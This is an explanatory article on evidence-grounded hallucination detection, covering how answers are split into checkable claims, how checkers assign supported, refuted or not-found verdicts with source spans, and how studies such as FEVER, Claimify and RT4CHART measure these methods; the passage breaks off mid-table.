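# Evidence-grounded hallucination detection: linking each flagged claim to the passage that supports or refutes it

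## What an evidence-grounded diagnostic contains

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI search summaries, often write from a text supplied with the request, such as an article to summarise, a transcript, or documents retrieved by a search. Answering from retrieved documents is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model that writes the answer is the generator, and the text it should keep to is the source. Generators sometimes make statements that contradict the source or have no basis in it. Researchers who check answers against a source call both kinds of statement hallucinations, even if they are true.

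Hallucination detectors look for such statements. Many return one number for the whole answer, or highlight the suspicious words. An evidence-grounded diagnostic returns a list of triples. Each triple holds a claim, which is one statement from the answer that a reader can check on its own; a verdict, which is supported, refuted or not found; and the evidence spans, the exact stretches of the source that justify the verdict. The model or program that reaches the verdicts is the checker. For an answer with n claims, the output is

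{(c₁, y₁, E₁), (c₂, y₂, E₂), …, (cₙ, yₙ, Eₙ)}

where yᵢ is the verdict on claim cᵢ and Eᵢ is the set of spans behind it. If yᵢ is "not found", Eᵢ must be empty. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, define the output of their checker this way, under the labels entailed, contradicted and baseless. (A passage entails a claim when a careful reader of the passage would conclude that the claim holds.) The prompt for a biomedical checker in *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) asks for the same parts, and it has a rule for mixed cases: a claim that the evidence partly supports and partly contradicts counts as refuted.

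A small invented example shows the parts at work. The source is a four-sentence report of a drug trial:

- s1: "The trial enrolled 240 adults at two hospitals."
- s2: "Pain scores were recorded weekly for eight weeks."
- s3: "Two patients in the drug group left the study because of nausea."
- s4: "Half of the participants received the drug and half a placebo."

An AI-written summary of the report contains four claims, and a correct diagnostic looks like this:

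| Claim | Verdict | Evidence spans |
|---|---|---|
| c1: "The trial enrolled 240 adults" | supported | s1 |
| c2: "120 adults received the drug" | supported | s1 and s4 |
| c3: "No participant left the study early" | refuted | s3 |
| c4: "The drug was approved in 2024" | not found | none |

The number 120 appears nowhere in the source. A reader has to halve the 240 in s1 to get it, so neither s1 nor s4 alone is enough to check c2.

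If a detector gave this summary a score of 0.4, the reader would know that something was wrong but would still have to check all four claims. A detector that highlights words would mark c3 and c4, probably in the same colour, though the two need different repairs. A reader can correct c3 from s3, but has to delete c4 or look it up elsewhere. Yu and colleagues give Vectara's commercial detector as an example of the bare score and LettuceDetect as an example of highlighting without a matching passage. Whole-answer judgments are still suitable for comparing models and filtering output, according to *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ. *Facts&Evidence* (2025), which presents an interactive checking tool, also accepts a yes-or-no label as an automatic guardrail, but argues that such a label gives a person deciding what to believe neither the reasoning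 nor the evidence.

### Where the format came from

The three verdicts and the requirement for evidence come from automated fact-checking. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by rewording and altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from then labelled it supported, refuted or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also had to record the sentences that justified their choice.

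The important part was the scoring rule, which gave a system credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if it also returned the right sentences. The best baseline in the paper chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, where guessing would get about 33%. Under the evidence rule, its accuracy fell to 31.87%, so more than a third of its correct labels came without the right evidence. That somewhat overstates the failure, because the recorded evidence was incomplete. The ordinary annotators had found only 72.36% of the usable sentences that expert annotators found by searching all of Wikipedia with no time limit. Some systems must have lost credit for good evidence that the annotators had not recorded.

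Three years later, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google (2021) extended the idea from human-written claims to model-generated text. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* proposed a standard called "Attributable to Identified Sources". The system must supply some part P of a body of text along with its statement s. The statement passes if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

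The test needs a statement that makes sense by itself. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" qualifies, but "He was 25 years old" does not, because the reader can't tell who "he" is. The annotators therefore first decided whether they understood the output without seeing the source, and only then compared the two. Rashkin and colleagues found that people were too forgiving of ambiguous sentences when they could see the source. Their standard has no separate label for refuted statements. It also doesn't assess whether a statement is true, and it leaves the quality of the source to other measures.

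### Supported is not the same as true

The verdict in a triple describes how a claim relates to a source. In the drug-trial example, c4 is "not found" even if the regulator did approve the drug in 2024. Similarly, c1 would still be "supported" if s1 contained a misprint and the trial had actually enrolled 204 adults.

Both situations occur in widely used products. The AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, on factual questions from a public benchmark. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91% of 1,609 overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. Another 52% had the correct answer but included at least one unsupported claim, which was not necessarily the answer itself. Oumi checked only whether the answer to the question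 was true, so nobody knows how many of the other unsupported claims were true.

*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's 2026 reprint of the New York Times article that prompted the study, also reports that correct answers became less well grounded after a model upgrade, with the unsupported share rising from 37% to 56%. According to Webb, those percentages are shares of all answers, right and wrong, to just 158 questions. Google objected that the benchmark contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. A benchmark closer to real searches may well produce different percentages, but the distinction between a correct answer and a supported one would remain.

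The opposite case, a claim that is supported but false, is easy to create. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, wrote a post ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. He recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his website gets little traffic. A day later, Google's summary put him first and cited his victory. A checker with that post as its source would have correctly returned "supported". The same newspaper article includes a clear case of "refuted", in which an AI Overview stated that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame but linked to the Hall's website, which lists him as an inductee.

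Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithfulness from factual correctness with two rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Let R be the reference text. The faithfulness rule flags an answer if it contains any claim c that R does not support (R ⊭ c). The factual-correctness rule flags it only if R contradicts some claim (R ⊨ ¬c) or some specific claim is false. "Not supported" is the weaker condition, since R can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. The rules agree on a correct answer with nothing added, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that R lacks, which only the faithfulness rule flags.

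Valjakka and colleagues treat that flag as an error in benchmarks of general knowledge, but accept it for summaries and RAG, where faithfulness is often the goal. For example, if a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority support, the answer should come from the company's current policy documents, because what the model learned in training may be out of date.

A three-verdict diagnostic gives the verdict "not found" both to correct claims that are missing from the source and to claims with no support at all, so the reader has to tell them apart. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a study of AI descriptions of places, judges where a claim came from separately from whether it is correct. In its worked example, a model was given a factual brief about a neighbourhood, and its description included the neighbourhood's correct name and a count of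 transit stations. Neither was in the brief, and the count had no other support. The study labels the name "recall" and the count "hallucination". *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) similarly separates fabricated sentences in summaries from sentences that outside knowledge supports.

### Does the cited work exist, does it support the claim, and did the generator use it?

People often fail to separate these questions when they call a citation "wrong". Most of the public examples come from law. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They also gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting prompts. The share of made-up or mismatched case citations was 1.23% for the best model, a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, and 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1.

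Checking whether a cited source exists is mostly a matter of looking it up. For example, one model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but a legal database shows a different case, Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co., at that location. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of references in AI survey papers, warns that a tool that treats every unanswered query as a possible fabrication will flag real works that no index covers. A diagnostic therefore needs separate labels for "not found" and "not checked". The audit also found two distorted references that carried the real paper's correct identifier, so checking the identifier alone would have missed the errors.

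Support is harder to check, and it is what the triple records. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, describes a filing that cites a genuine case, Zubulake v. UBS Warburg, for a quotation that does not appear in the opinion. To measure how well models detect such errors, Verma altered real legal citations in controlled ways, then gave each model the passage and the text at the cited location. Fourteen model configurations caught 93–100% of the errors when the citation pointed to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a page on the right topic whether or not it supported the proposition. Some of the altered pages may have supported it, since legal analysts agreed with the intended labels 84–88% of the time on a sample of 23 citations per dataset. That disagreement is too small to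 explain the results on court opinions, where every model's catch rate was at least 39 percentage points lower for wrong pages than for unrelated cases. On briefs, the gap for the best models was only about 16 points, and faulty labels could account for much of it.

Newer tools run the two checks one after the other. Georgia Tech's Mellea-LRC extracts the case citations from a filing, checks that each is real and then checks that it supports the text. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reports that the tool's makers tested it on 26 filings with falsified citations and that it took about eight minutes per document, but gives no accuracy figure. For scientific manuscripts, *RefVerifier* (2026) checks the details of each reference, retrieves the paper, locates the relevant passage and predicts a verdict with an explanation.

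Checking a citation is the same task as checking a summary. In *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), the citing sentence is the claim and the cited work is the source. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) uses finer verdicts, with six grades: unrelated, peripheral, misreported, contradicted, partially supported and accurate. "Unrelated" and "peripheral" both amount to "not found", and "misreported" and "contradicted" to "refuted". "Partially supported", for a claim that goes beyond what the paper shows, matches none of the three verdicts, so a checker without it must assign such claims to one of the others.

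The triple for c1 doesn't show whether the generator used the passage, because it would look the same if the model had written c1 from memory and attached s1 afterwards (post-rationalization). Outsiders usually cannot tell which happened, and Oumi had to assume that Google's model had read the text fragments that its overviews cited.

### What a good evidence span needs

The span should be verbatim, so that a program can confirm by plain text comparison that it occurs in the source. Liu and colleagues built test cases by changing a word or two inside real quotations. In one, a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions", which keeps the meaning but makes the quotation false.

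The evidence should also be sufficient for the verdict. FEVER annotators tested this by asking whether the selected sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe the claim true, or stronger reason to believe it false. People find this harder than choosing the label. When Thorne and colleagues reviewed 227 annotated examples, only four had the wrong label, and most of the faulty ones had the right label but too little evidence. They also discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian". A sentence calling her a Colombian singer refutes it only if the annotator assumes she doesn't hold a second citizenship, so the proper verdict is "not enough info".

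The length of the evidence matters because someone has to read it. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one FEVER expert collected 34 additional sentences, most of them film credits, although one would have been enough. Citing an entire court opinion gives the reader even more unnecessary text.

Finally, the reader should be able to understand the span on its own. "His debut solo album was 'Wonderwall Music'" is useless to a reader who doesn't know who "his" refers to, and s4 doesn't identify the participants or the drug. This requirement conflicts with the others. Replacing "his" with "George Harrison's" would help the reader, but the span would no longer be verbatim, and adding the preceding sentence would make it longer. A tool can show the document's title next to the quotation, or mark any words it inserts.

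### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score these systems against gold labels, which are human annotations that they treat as correct. Say an answer set contains 10 hallucinated claims according to the gold labels. A checker flags 12 claims, and 9 of those are among the 10. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 9/12 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of hallucinations it caught, is 9/10 = 0.90. F1 combines the two:

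F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 ≈ 0.82

F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall than their average is, so a checker cannot get a high F1 by flagging every claim.

Recall alone can make a system look better than it is. With search tools, GPT-5 reached 84.4% recall on Liu and colleagues' legal benchmark, with an F1 of 55.0%. If both figures come from the same counts, they imply a precision of about 41%, so more than half of the flags were false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in that benchmark were bad. In a document with a smaller share of bad citations, the same checker would have fewer errors to find and more sound citations to flag by mistake, so its precision would drop.

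The same measures apply to evidence. The gold evidence for c2 in the drug trial is s1 and s4. A checker that returns only s4 has precision 1.0 and recall 0.5, while one that returns all four sentences has precision 0.5 and recall 1.0, so both get an F1 of 0.67. But a reader can work out 120 from all four sentences and not from s4 alone. FEVER's accuracy rule separates the two cases because it gives credit only when the checker returns a complete set of the necessary sentences.

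## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

The four claims in the drug-trial example came ready-made. A real answer is running text, in which one sentence can hold several facts, an opinion and a pronoun that depends on the sentence before. Suppose the AI-written summary had begun:

"This was an impressive study. It enrolled 240 adults, but only half of them received the drug."

Before looking for evidence, a program has to pick out the statements in an answer that a source could support or refute, split them into individual claims, and make each claim understandable on its own. It also has to record which words of the answer each claim came from, so that a reader can find a flagged claim in the text.

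### From sentences to claims

Claimify, a method from Microsoft Research, splits an answer into checkable claims mostly through three prompts to a language model. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) call these steps selection, disambiguation and decomposition in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. The model receives each sentence along with the user's question and some of the surrounding text.

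Selection removes content that can't be verified. In the example, it drops the first sentence and keeps the second. If a sentence mixes verifiable and unverifiable content, as in "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", the model rewrites it without the unverifiable part ("iconic").

Disambiguation deals with wording that has more than one reading. The ambiguity may come from an unclear reference, as in "They will update the policy next year", or from the grammar. For example, a sentence crediting AI with progress in renewable energy and farming at Company A and Company B could mean both fields at both companies, or one field at each. The model chooses a reading only if the context would probably lead most readers to the same one. Otherwise, Claimify discards the entire sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids guessing, but a diagnostic should then mark the sentence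 as "not checked".

Decomposition splits the sentence and adds missing context in square brackets. The example would become:

- "[The drug trial] enrolled 240 adults"
- "Only half of the [240 adults in the drug trial] received the drug"

The brackets show which words the model inferred, since these are less reliable than the answer's own words.

All three steps must preserve negations, quantities, dates and hedges. Without "only half", the second claim would become "The adults in the trial received the drug", which source sentence s4 refutes but which does not appear in the summary. Dropping a hedge also changes the claim, since "may reduce pain" needs weaker evidence than "reduces pain".

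Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extraction methods on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, running all of them on GPT-4o:

| Method | Claims that follow from the answer | Verifiable details covered | Sentences without factual claims left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 97.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 6.5% |
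| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 2.7% |

VeriScore rarely extracts a claim that doesn't follow from the answer, but it misses almost half of the details, so those are never checked. DnD misses the fewest details, but about one in nine of its claims doesn't follow from the answer. SAFE and DnD extract claims from nearly every sentence that contains none, probably because their prompts give no instructions for such sentences. GPT-4o also judged whether the claims followed from the answers, and Metropolitansky and Larson disagreed with it on five of the 80 claims they labelled themselves.

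### How small should a claim be?

The simplest unit is the sentence. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) found that models spotted verifiable content about as well in sentences as in smaller facts, so it used sentences, which take less work to process. But when a whole sentence gets one verdict, the reader can't tell which part failed.

FActScore, a 2023 method for scoring AI-written biographies, popularised a smaller unit, the "atomic fact", which is a short statement with one piece of information. It splits the text into these facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. But it is hard to say when a fact is atomic. Metropolitansky and Larson divide "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into one claim per state, then show that these claims could be split further, down to "California exists".

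Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, use grammar to decide how finely to split a text. Their method, QASemConsistency, finds predicates, which are words for events or states such as "bought" or "death", and writes one question-answer pair for each detail attached to a predicate (an argument). "Mary bought a book yesterday" gives "Who bought something? Mary", "What did someone buy? A book" and "When did someone buy something? Yesterday". "Someone" and "something" replace the other details so that each pair tests only one.

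Cattan and colleagues compare these units on an AI-written news summary with three errors. The source article is about a man who died during a measles epidemic in Swansea. He had measles, but a post-mortem could not establish whether it killed him, and his inquest had yet to open. According to the summary, he was "a man who died of measles", the inquest has already opened, and the post-mortem "failed to establish how he got the illness".

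| Error in the summary | FActScore claim that fails | Question-answer pair that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Measles was the cause of death | "The man died of measles" | "How someone died? from measles" |
| The post-mortem was meant to show how he caught it | "The post-mortem examination failed to establish how he got measles" | "What didn't something establish? how he got the illness" |
| The inquest has already opened | "An inquest into the death of a man has been opened" | "What has been opened? An inquest into the death of a man" |

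FActScore's instructions produce five claims, and four of them fail. "The man died of measles" fails even though the man did die, and a reader can't tell from the verdict alone which half is wrong. The question-answer pairs separate the two halves, so "Who died? A man" passes. Highlighting has a similar problem, since human annotators marked the words "how he got the illness" although the man did get the illness.

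Seven of the 12 question-answer pairs that Cattan and colleagues print pass. Three of the five failures come from the same mistake about the post-mortem, so the score is not a count of errors. The separation is also imperfect, since one pair that passes, "Who was examined? A man who died of measles", repeats the false cause of death in its answer.

Their full dataset has 3,098 pairs from summaries, biographies and answers by AI search engines. Each sentence produced 6.3 pairs on average, compared with 4.1 FActScore claims. For 27% of predicates, some pairs passed and others failed, so one verdict per predicate would have hidden the difference.

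Three people judged each pair. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.72 for summaries, 0.67 for search answers and 0.78 or 0.79 for biographies (the paper gives both figures). The annotators who had earlier highlighted words in the same collection of summaries reached only 0.35. Cattan and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the small unit, but they also trained their annotators and gave them regular feedback, which may explain part of the difference.

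The task was harder for models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of supported and unsupported question-answer pairs that a checker labels correctly, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o, the best model in the test, scored 75.7% on summaries, 82.4% on biographies and 79.2% on search answers. The question form seems to help. When the researchers turned the pairs into plain statements, another model's balanced accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.3 points, though a small model did the rewriting and may have introduced errors. QASemConsistency puts "refuted" and "not found" under a single label, "not supported", which is a clear gap for a diagnostic that needs three verdicts.

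### Linking claims back to the answer

Once a model has rewritten a statement, it may no longer match any words in the answer. Claimify extracts claims one sentence at a time, so each claim's source sentence is known. *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extracts claims from the entire answer and has to restore the link afterwards. It converts claims and sentences into vectors that represent their meaning, then assigns each claim to the most similar sentence, or to none if the similarity is below 0.5. A false claim with no assigned sentence is missing from the sentence-level results, even if the checker identified it as false.

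*Enoki* (2026) presents a tool that avoids this matching by building claims from the answer's own words. It extracts facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, checks them against the evidence, and highlights the words behind any fact that fails. The same facts thus provide both a list of claims and a highlighted answer. The paper reports results competitive with strong claim-level systems at lower cost, and better results at locating the wrong words.

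The model card for s-nlp's *Enoki OpenIE Encoder*, a small extractor that works without a large language model, uses the example sentence "Apple acquired Beats Electronics for $3 billion in 2014". The extractor returns two facts, (Apple, acquired, Beats Electronics) and (Apple, acquired for, $3 billion). If the price were wrong, the tool could highlight "$3 billion". But neither fact contains the year, so a wrong year would go unchecked. The example leaves out facts with a confidence below 0.7. A lower cut-off might recover the year, but would also let in more bad extractions.

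### How splitting causes wrong verdicts

A dropped qualifier can cause a false alarm. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence saying that John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views on a podcast about electric vehicles. A splitter might drop the context and produce the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". If a checker then finds that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare, it may reject the claim even though the original sentence had no error.

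To measure the problem, they wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible and searched the web separately for both. Adding context changed the verdict for about 12–13% of claims with each of the four extraction methods. For another 7–10%, both versions were judged supported, but the evidence found for the original didn't support the longer version. For example, a splitter could turn a sentence calling Stephen Miller "the architect" of Trump's immigration policies into a claim that Miller is an architect, and a search might then find a John Miller who designs buildings. This is a serious error for a tool that shows its evidence, even though the verdict is correct. It is probably less common when the source is one supplied article, which is unlikely to mention two people named Miller.

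Another remedy is to keep the claim short and show the checker its context separately, as Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2025) do in *DnDScore*.

Splitting too finely can also remove the part that was wrong. Suppose the drug-trial summary had included this sentence: "Pain scores were recorded for only eight weeks because two patients left with nausea." Splitting it at "because" gives one claim about the eight weeks, which s2 supports, and one about the two patients, which s3 supports. Both claims pass, but the invented causal link between them is never checked. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) found in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that splitting had lost causal or comparative relations in some of the cases where it turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

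Splitting an answer too little can also hide errors. In its error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring failure in which a claim with several parts passed verification even though the evidence supported only some of them.

Finally, a splitter may add something that wasn't in the answer. According to *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), FActScore counts such errors against the generator, so its scores depend on the splitter. Showing each claim next to the original sentence lets a reader catch these errors.

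Some splitting errors can be repaired. Hu and colleagues had a model look for these errors and revise the claims, which raised the checker's balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0% on FActScore-style claims from ChatGPT answers.

### How the choice of unit changes verdicts

Hu and colleagues also ran the same inputs through several splitters and checkers. On single claims from Wikipedia, the checker MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% without splitting. Splitting with FActScore's method, which produced about four pieces per claim, lowered that to 71.1%. The same splitting raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weaker checker, from 54.8% to 56.9%.

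They explain the difference as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity k, where k_o is the complexity of the original text and k_d that of the pieces. Let e be the error rate from searching for evidence once, and E the combined error from splitting and from searching for every piece. The gain from splitting is then

A(k_d) × (1 − E) − A(k_o) × (1 − e)

Suppose e is 0.05 and E is 0.15. A strong checker whose accuracy rises from 0.80 on the original to 0.88 on the pieces drops slightly, from 0.76 to about 0.75, once these error rates are included. A weak checker whose accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.75 still improves, from 0.52 to 0.64. These numbers are invented, and Hu and colleagues did not measure the error rates separately, so the formula explains the pattern but does not predict when splitting will help.

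Their test on inputs of different lengths fits the explanation. They built inputs of one to nine claims from Copilot answers and had a model split each input into a fixed number of pieces. For single claims, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For inputs of nine claims, F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

Other results are just as mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and gave smaller checkers no consistent gain, at two to four times the cost. Splitting improved results on numerical claims in *QuanTemp* (2024) but lowered them in *Think Right, Not More* (2025), where some sub-questions concerned side issues and misled the model. Zhang, in *Rethinking Atomic Decomposition for LLM Judges*, points out that prompts that ask for splitting tend to be longer and more detailed, so an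 apparent benefit may come from the better prompt.

The evidence given with each sub-claim also matters. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on rumours from Twitter. Macro-F1, which averages F1 over the possible verdicts, was 0.564 without splitting. It rose to 0.627 when the model received each sub-claim with its own evidence and a human verdict on that sub-claim. Without the human verdicts it was 0.549, so matched evidence alone did not produce the gain. On another dataset, repeating all the evidence after every sub-claim lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

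One response is to fit the splitter to the checker. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a system that learned by trial and error how finely to split, and the best claim size depended on the checker. It also reports gains of up to 6.24 points in macro-F1 for *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, which trains a splitter on feedback from its checker.

Most of these experiments score a single verdict on the entire input. They are good evidence against splitting simple claims just to raise accuracy. But readers of an evidence-grounded diagnostic also need to know which part of a sentence a passage supports or refutes, which is a separate reason to split.

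### Writing the claim and the search query together

A claim has to include enough context to make sense by itself, whereas a search query should be short and focus on the detail most likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write both in one pass. They generated the training examples with a larger model and kept only those that met their standards for claims and queries. At first, only 61.8% of the claims were self-contained, while the pass rate for every other criterion was above 90%.

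Using Google Search for evidence, JointCQ correctly classified 74.2% of 1,000 English and Chinese answers as hallucinated or not. FacTool, an earlier system that also searches for evidence, classified 71.4% correctly. Their F1 scores were almost equal, at 77.3% and 76.9%. JointCQ's advantage was larger for individual sentences, at 5 to 8 points of accuracy and 3 to 4 points of F1.

The separate queries clearly contributed, since sentence-level F1 fell by 4.82 points when Xu and colleagues used the claims themselves as queries. The benefit of writing claims and queries in one pass is less certain. Results also dropped when they replaced the trained model with two separate prompts, but that change removed both the training and the single pass.

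## Searching the source and reaching a verdict on each claim

After a program splits an answer into claims, a checker finds the passages relevant to each claim and chooses a verdict. If the answer came from a supplied article or a set of retrieved documents, the checker searches only those. Otherwise, it has to search the web for evidence.

### Entailment classifiers and model judges

An entailment classifier is a fairly small language model that takes a passage and a claim and outputs the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The three probabilities add up to 1. The classifier can't generate text, so it can't quote the passage, and whichever passage scored highest serves as the evidence.

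Researchers had trained these classifiers on pairs of sentences, and early attempts to check summaries against whole documents performed poorly. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, attributed this to the difference in length. They split the documents into sentences, scored pairs of sentences and combined the scores. This method achieved a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets, 5 points better than earlier work.

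A newer system, HallDetect, tries passages of several sizes. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, cut the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives at most 31 passages to compare with each claim. The score for claim c is

Score(c) = max P(entails | k, c) − max P(contradicts | k, c)

where each maximum is taken separately over all passages k. Take c3 from the drug trial, "No participant left the study early", and suppose that no passage scores above 0.05 for support while the one with s3 scores 0.96 for contradiction. The result is −0.91, so the source refutes the claim. For c4, about the drug's approval, every passage is mostly neutral. Both maxima are small and the score is close to zero, which HallDetect treats as unsupported. But a source that contradicts itself can also give a score near zero,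 such as 0.90 − 0.88, so a diagnostic should keep both probabilities.

HallDetect beat methods of similar cost on three of four benchmarks. Those benchmarks have labels only for whole answers, so it is unknown how often its verdicts on individual claims are correct or how often it links a claim to the right passage.

The alternative is to give a large language model the claim and the source, and ask for a verdict and a quotation. A model judge can combine distant sentences and do the arithmetic that c2 needs. Huo, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2023), in *Retrieving Supporting Evidence for LLMs Generated Answers*, tested an early version by having GPT-3.5 compare its own answers with retrieved passages. They checked 100 cases of each verdict by hand and found 71 to 80 of each 100 correct. Numbers were a common cause of errors. In one case, GPT-3.5 accepted 111 as a phone company's helpline although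 the retrieved answer listed different numbers.

Judges have improved since then, but small checkers can come close to them on average accuracy. *MiniCheck* describes a 770-million-parameter checker that matched GPT-4 at 1/400 of the cost. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports a similar comparison with current models on 495 claims. Jev, a commercial model that returns a label and a probability but no text, reached a balanced accuracy of 73.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 73.8% at 187 times the cost.

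The two made different mistakes, however. Of the 198 unsupported claims, Jev wrongly accepted 46 and Astra 28. Jev made up for this by correctly accepting more of the supported claims, but missing unsupported claims is the worse error in a tool meant to catch hallucinations. Sending only Jev's least confident verdicts to Astra cost two-thirds less than using Astra alone, at about the same accuracy, but sending a random selection worked just as well. Neither model had to provide evidence in this test. Astra's replies averaged ten tokens (words or parts of words), and a judge that also quoted evidence would have to write more, which would cost more.

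### Why long sources are difficult

Many classifiers can process only a short text at once. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) cut every source to 400 words to fit a classifier's limit of 512 tokens, so the classifier did not receive any evidence after that point.

Truncating the input can greatly reduce the share of hallucinations a detector finds. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, tested detectors that read the source and the answer together and mark unsupported words. The documents averaged about 17,500 tokens. A model limited to 8,000 tokens truncated 95% of the samples and found 6% of the hallucinations, while one with room for 32,000 tokens found 55%. A language model had planted these hallucinations, so recall on natural errors may differ.

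Splitting the source into chunks avoids truncation but can separate facts that a claim combines. *Verify with Caution* (2025) ran the same checker with and without chunking on documents of more than 500 words. With chunking, the checker accepted fewer of the supported claims but also rejected more of the unsupported ones. HallDetect's passages can instead be too long. It makes at most 31, so they grow with the source, and in a 16,000-word report even the smallest would have about 1,000 words.

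On a sample of FEVER claims, *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) found the highest accuracy, 94.3%, with chunks of 15 sentences. Accuracy was lower with chunks of fewer than five sentences, probably because they cut off necessary context, and slightly lower with chunks of more than 15.

Model judges can read much longer texts, but they don't use all parts of them equally well. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, placed the correct evidence at different points in unrelated filler text. Accuracy generally fell as the prompt grew, and was lowest when the evidence was somewhere in the middle. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B judged 62% of claims correctly with no evidence, 82% with the evidence and no filler, and only 52% when the evidence was halfway through a prompt of about 16,000 tokens.

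The larger and newer Qwen3-32B stayed between 76% and 83% at the same position, whatever the length. Stronger models reduce the problem, but *LongNovel* (2026) still found a downward trend in commercial models as sources approached 100,000 tokens. This does not make classifiers the better choice for long texts, since *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) found a plain prompted judge competitive with specialised detectors on RAG benchmarks, including one with sources of up to 94,000 characters.

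### RT4CHART: checking the chunks, then the whole source

RT4CHART, the checker by Yu and colleagues, uses a model judge and reads the source twice. In the first pass, the judge compares each claim with one chunk at a time. The chunks are windows of W consecutive sentences, and neighbouring chunks share O sentences, so that a fact spread over two adjacent sentences is less likely to be cut in half. A source of m sentences gives

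K = 1 + ⌈(m − W) / (W − O)⌉

chunks, if m is at least W. The judge returns supported, refuted or not found for every chunk, and a fixed rule merges these verdicts:

1. If any chunk refutes the claim, the merged verdict is refuted.
2. Otherwise, if any chunk supports it, the merged verdict is supported.
3. Otherwise, it is not found.

Support outranks "not found" because most chunks have nothing to do with any given claim. Ranking refutation first is cautious, but it lets one misreading override several correct verdicts. If a judge wrongly refutes a sound claim in 2% of chunks, and its errors are independent, a sound claim compared with ten chunks has an 18% chance of at least one false refutation (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

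In the second pass, the judge reads the whole source and reaches a new verdict. If the first pass found a chunk that supports or refutes the claim, the prompt names it as a place to look; otherwise the judge gets no hint. Either way, the judge has to extract the evidence again from the full text, because the surrounding text can change what a chunk means. For example, one chunk might state that a trial began with 200 adults and another that 40 more joined later. The first chunk alone appears to refute "The trial enrolled 240 adults", but the full source supports the claim.

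The table shows the drug-trial claims with chunks of two sentences overlapping by one, for a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Claim | s1–s2 | s2–s3 | s3–s4 | Merged verdict | Second pass | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1: "The trial enrolled 240 adults" | supported | not found | not found | supported | supported | s1 |
| c2: "120 adults received the drug" | not found | not found | not found | not found | **supported** | s1 and s4 |
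| c3: "No participant left the study early" | not found | refuted | refuted | refuted | refuted | s3 |
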